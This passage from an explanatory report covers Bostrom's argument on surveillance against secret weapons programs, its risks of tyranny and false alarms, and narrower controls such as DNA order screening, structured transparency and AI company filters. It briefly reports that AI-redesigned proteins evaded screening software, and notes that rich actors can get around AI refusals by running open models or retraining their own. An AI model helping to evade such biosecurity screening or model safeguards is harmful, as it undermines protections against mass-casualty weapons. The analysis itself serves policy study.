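
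If doubling the monitoring budget halved the share of attempts that escape detection, governments in the richer economy would have to spend 3.2 times as large a share of output on monitoring as they do now to keep E at 0.01. That should be affordable, because international inspections now cost so little. But extra money may not keep improving detection at this rate, because some programs may use a method that no existing sensor or informant can detect.

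Good monitoring might also lower a, the likelihood that each actor attempts a program, because people who expect the police to catch them may not try. If the 32,000 actors were each a tenth as likely to attempt a program as before, stopping 97 per cent of attempts would be enough. Such deterrence should work well on companies but poorly on people who expect the world to end soon.

### Abuse, tyranny and states that refuse

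A government able to find every secret weapons program could also find every secret opposition meeting. Bostrom accepts that total surveillance could help despots avoid rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. It could also make people guarded and conventional, because everything they said would be on record. If a world government ran the system and fell into the wrong hands, there might be no outside power to correct it. Governments killed tens of millions of their own people in the twentieth century, far more than any private group has. Giving them this power could therefore replace the danger of mass death from secret weapons programs with the danger of mass killing by governments.

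False alarms would harm people as well as waste inspectors' time. If the system wrongly marked one person in 100,000 as a plotter, it would accuse 83,000 innocent people worldwide. If there were 100 real plotters and it caught them all, it would accuse about 830 innocent people for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

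Bostrom suggests building the monitoring system in advance, because a discovery might give the world only days or hours of warning, but leaving it mostly unused until a danger appears. The case for building early is weaker when the danger comes from economic growth, because governments can watch private fortunes grow over several years. Even so, Bostrom notes that an international agreement can take decades. He also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that a network of compulsory home cameras would be hard to dismantle and too useful to a government that wanted to misuse it.

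If totalitarianism radicalises people, as Ćirković proposes, total surveillance could also raise a. Surveillance that cut m from 10 to 1 per cent would still reduce the danger unless it made attempts ten times more likely. No evidence suggests or rules out an effect that large. Living under such a regime would be a further harm.

Surveillance also has to cover every country. Suppose that 5 per cent of 32,000 capable actors live in countries that refuse to take part and stop nobody. Even if every other country stopped every attempt, E would be 0.16, or one catastrophe every six years. Determined builders would also move to those countries, as OTRAG did. For a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, Bostrom concludes that every state would have to take part. That would require forcing powerful countries to accept monitoring, which could cause a war.

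Bostrom argues that the danger is one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that people have to weigh this reason against others. He does not conclude that the world should build the Panopticon.

### Narrower ways to watch

As economies grow, the richest actors would be able to afford a weapons program first, so governments would not need to monitor everyone. Monitoring 32,000 capable actors at a million dollars each per year would cost 32 billion dollars, or 0.025 per cent of current world output. The cost would reach that of the Panopticon only if more than a million actors could afford a program. Tax authorities, auditors and banks already keep records on large firms and fortunes. But the owners of those firms and fortunes are also the people best able to lobby against closer inspection, and some could hide their spending by routing it through other companies.

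Governments can also control the equipment, materials and skills that a program needs. They already license private firms that enrich uranium or launch rockets. Bostrom proposes a similar approach for biology, with a few closely monitored companies making DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own machines. He also suggests background checks for staff in sensitive laboratories and better protection for whistleblowers. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States has vetted people who work with the most dangerous germs. Bostrom points out that a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules, and that such rules mostly control samples of germs, although information and equipment increasingly matter more.

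Ćirković proposes mapping how technologies depend on one another, so that people can identify dangerous lines of research before anyone pursues them. Much of that map is already known for existing weapons, but governments could still use it to identify the few purchases that are hardest for a weapons builder to avoid.

Checks on purchases can be effective because a large program has to buy many things. If a builder makes 26 controlled purchases and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing the program, 0.3 per cent of programs escape detection, which is the level the earlier calculation required. With five purchases, 33 per cent escape. These checks would weaken if robots let builders make more parts in-house, or if sellers all relied on the same flawed list of suspicious customers.

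In 2025, governments acted on such checks mainly for DNA orders. In May, President Trump ordered a revision of the American rules on screening orders for dangerous sequences, but officials missed the August deadline. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan proposed that institutions with federal research money be required to buy from companies that screen both orders and customers. In December, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make checks compulsory for sellers of certain products. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that autumn that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise their genes. After the software makers improved their tools, about 3 per cent of the sequences most likely to work still got through. Screening therefore has to keep improving along with AI, although the 3 per cent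 figure is not the share of weapons programs that would escape, since a builder might need several such orders.

Some inspections can also protect privacy. Bostrom uses the term "structured transparency" for systems that show each official only the information needed for a decision and run only if several independent parties agree. In one version of the Panopticon, 100 randomly chosen citizens would watch an anonymous recording, and the authorities would see who was in it only if at least ten of the citizens thought it needed investigation. SecureDNA, a free screening service, already applies part of this idea by using cryptography to check DNA orders against a list of hazards without seeing the customer's sequence or revealing the list. Such methods make inspection easier for honest firms to accept, but they cannot be used at a site that nobody has declared.

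AI companies can monitor their customers too. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters that check conversations as they happen and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require them to report every customer who asks about weapons. A duty that broad would produce a huge number of false alarms, as inspecting a million factories would.

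Filters and refusals also do little against the richest actors, who could run an open model on their own computers or train a new one. AI developers are among the richest and most skilled private actors, and they can change what their own models refuse to do. Detecting a weapons program inside such a company would depend heavily on its staff, and the California law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.
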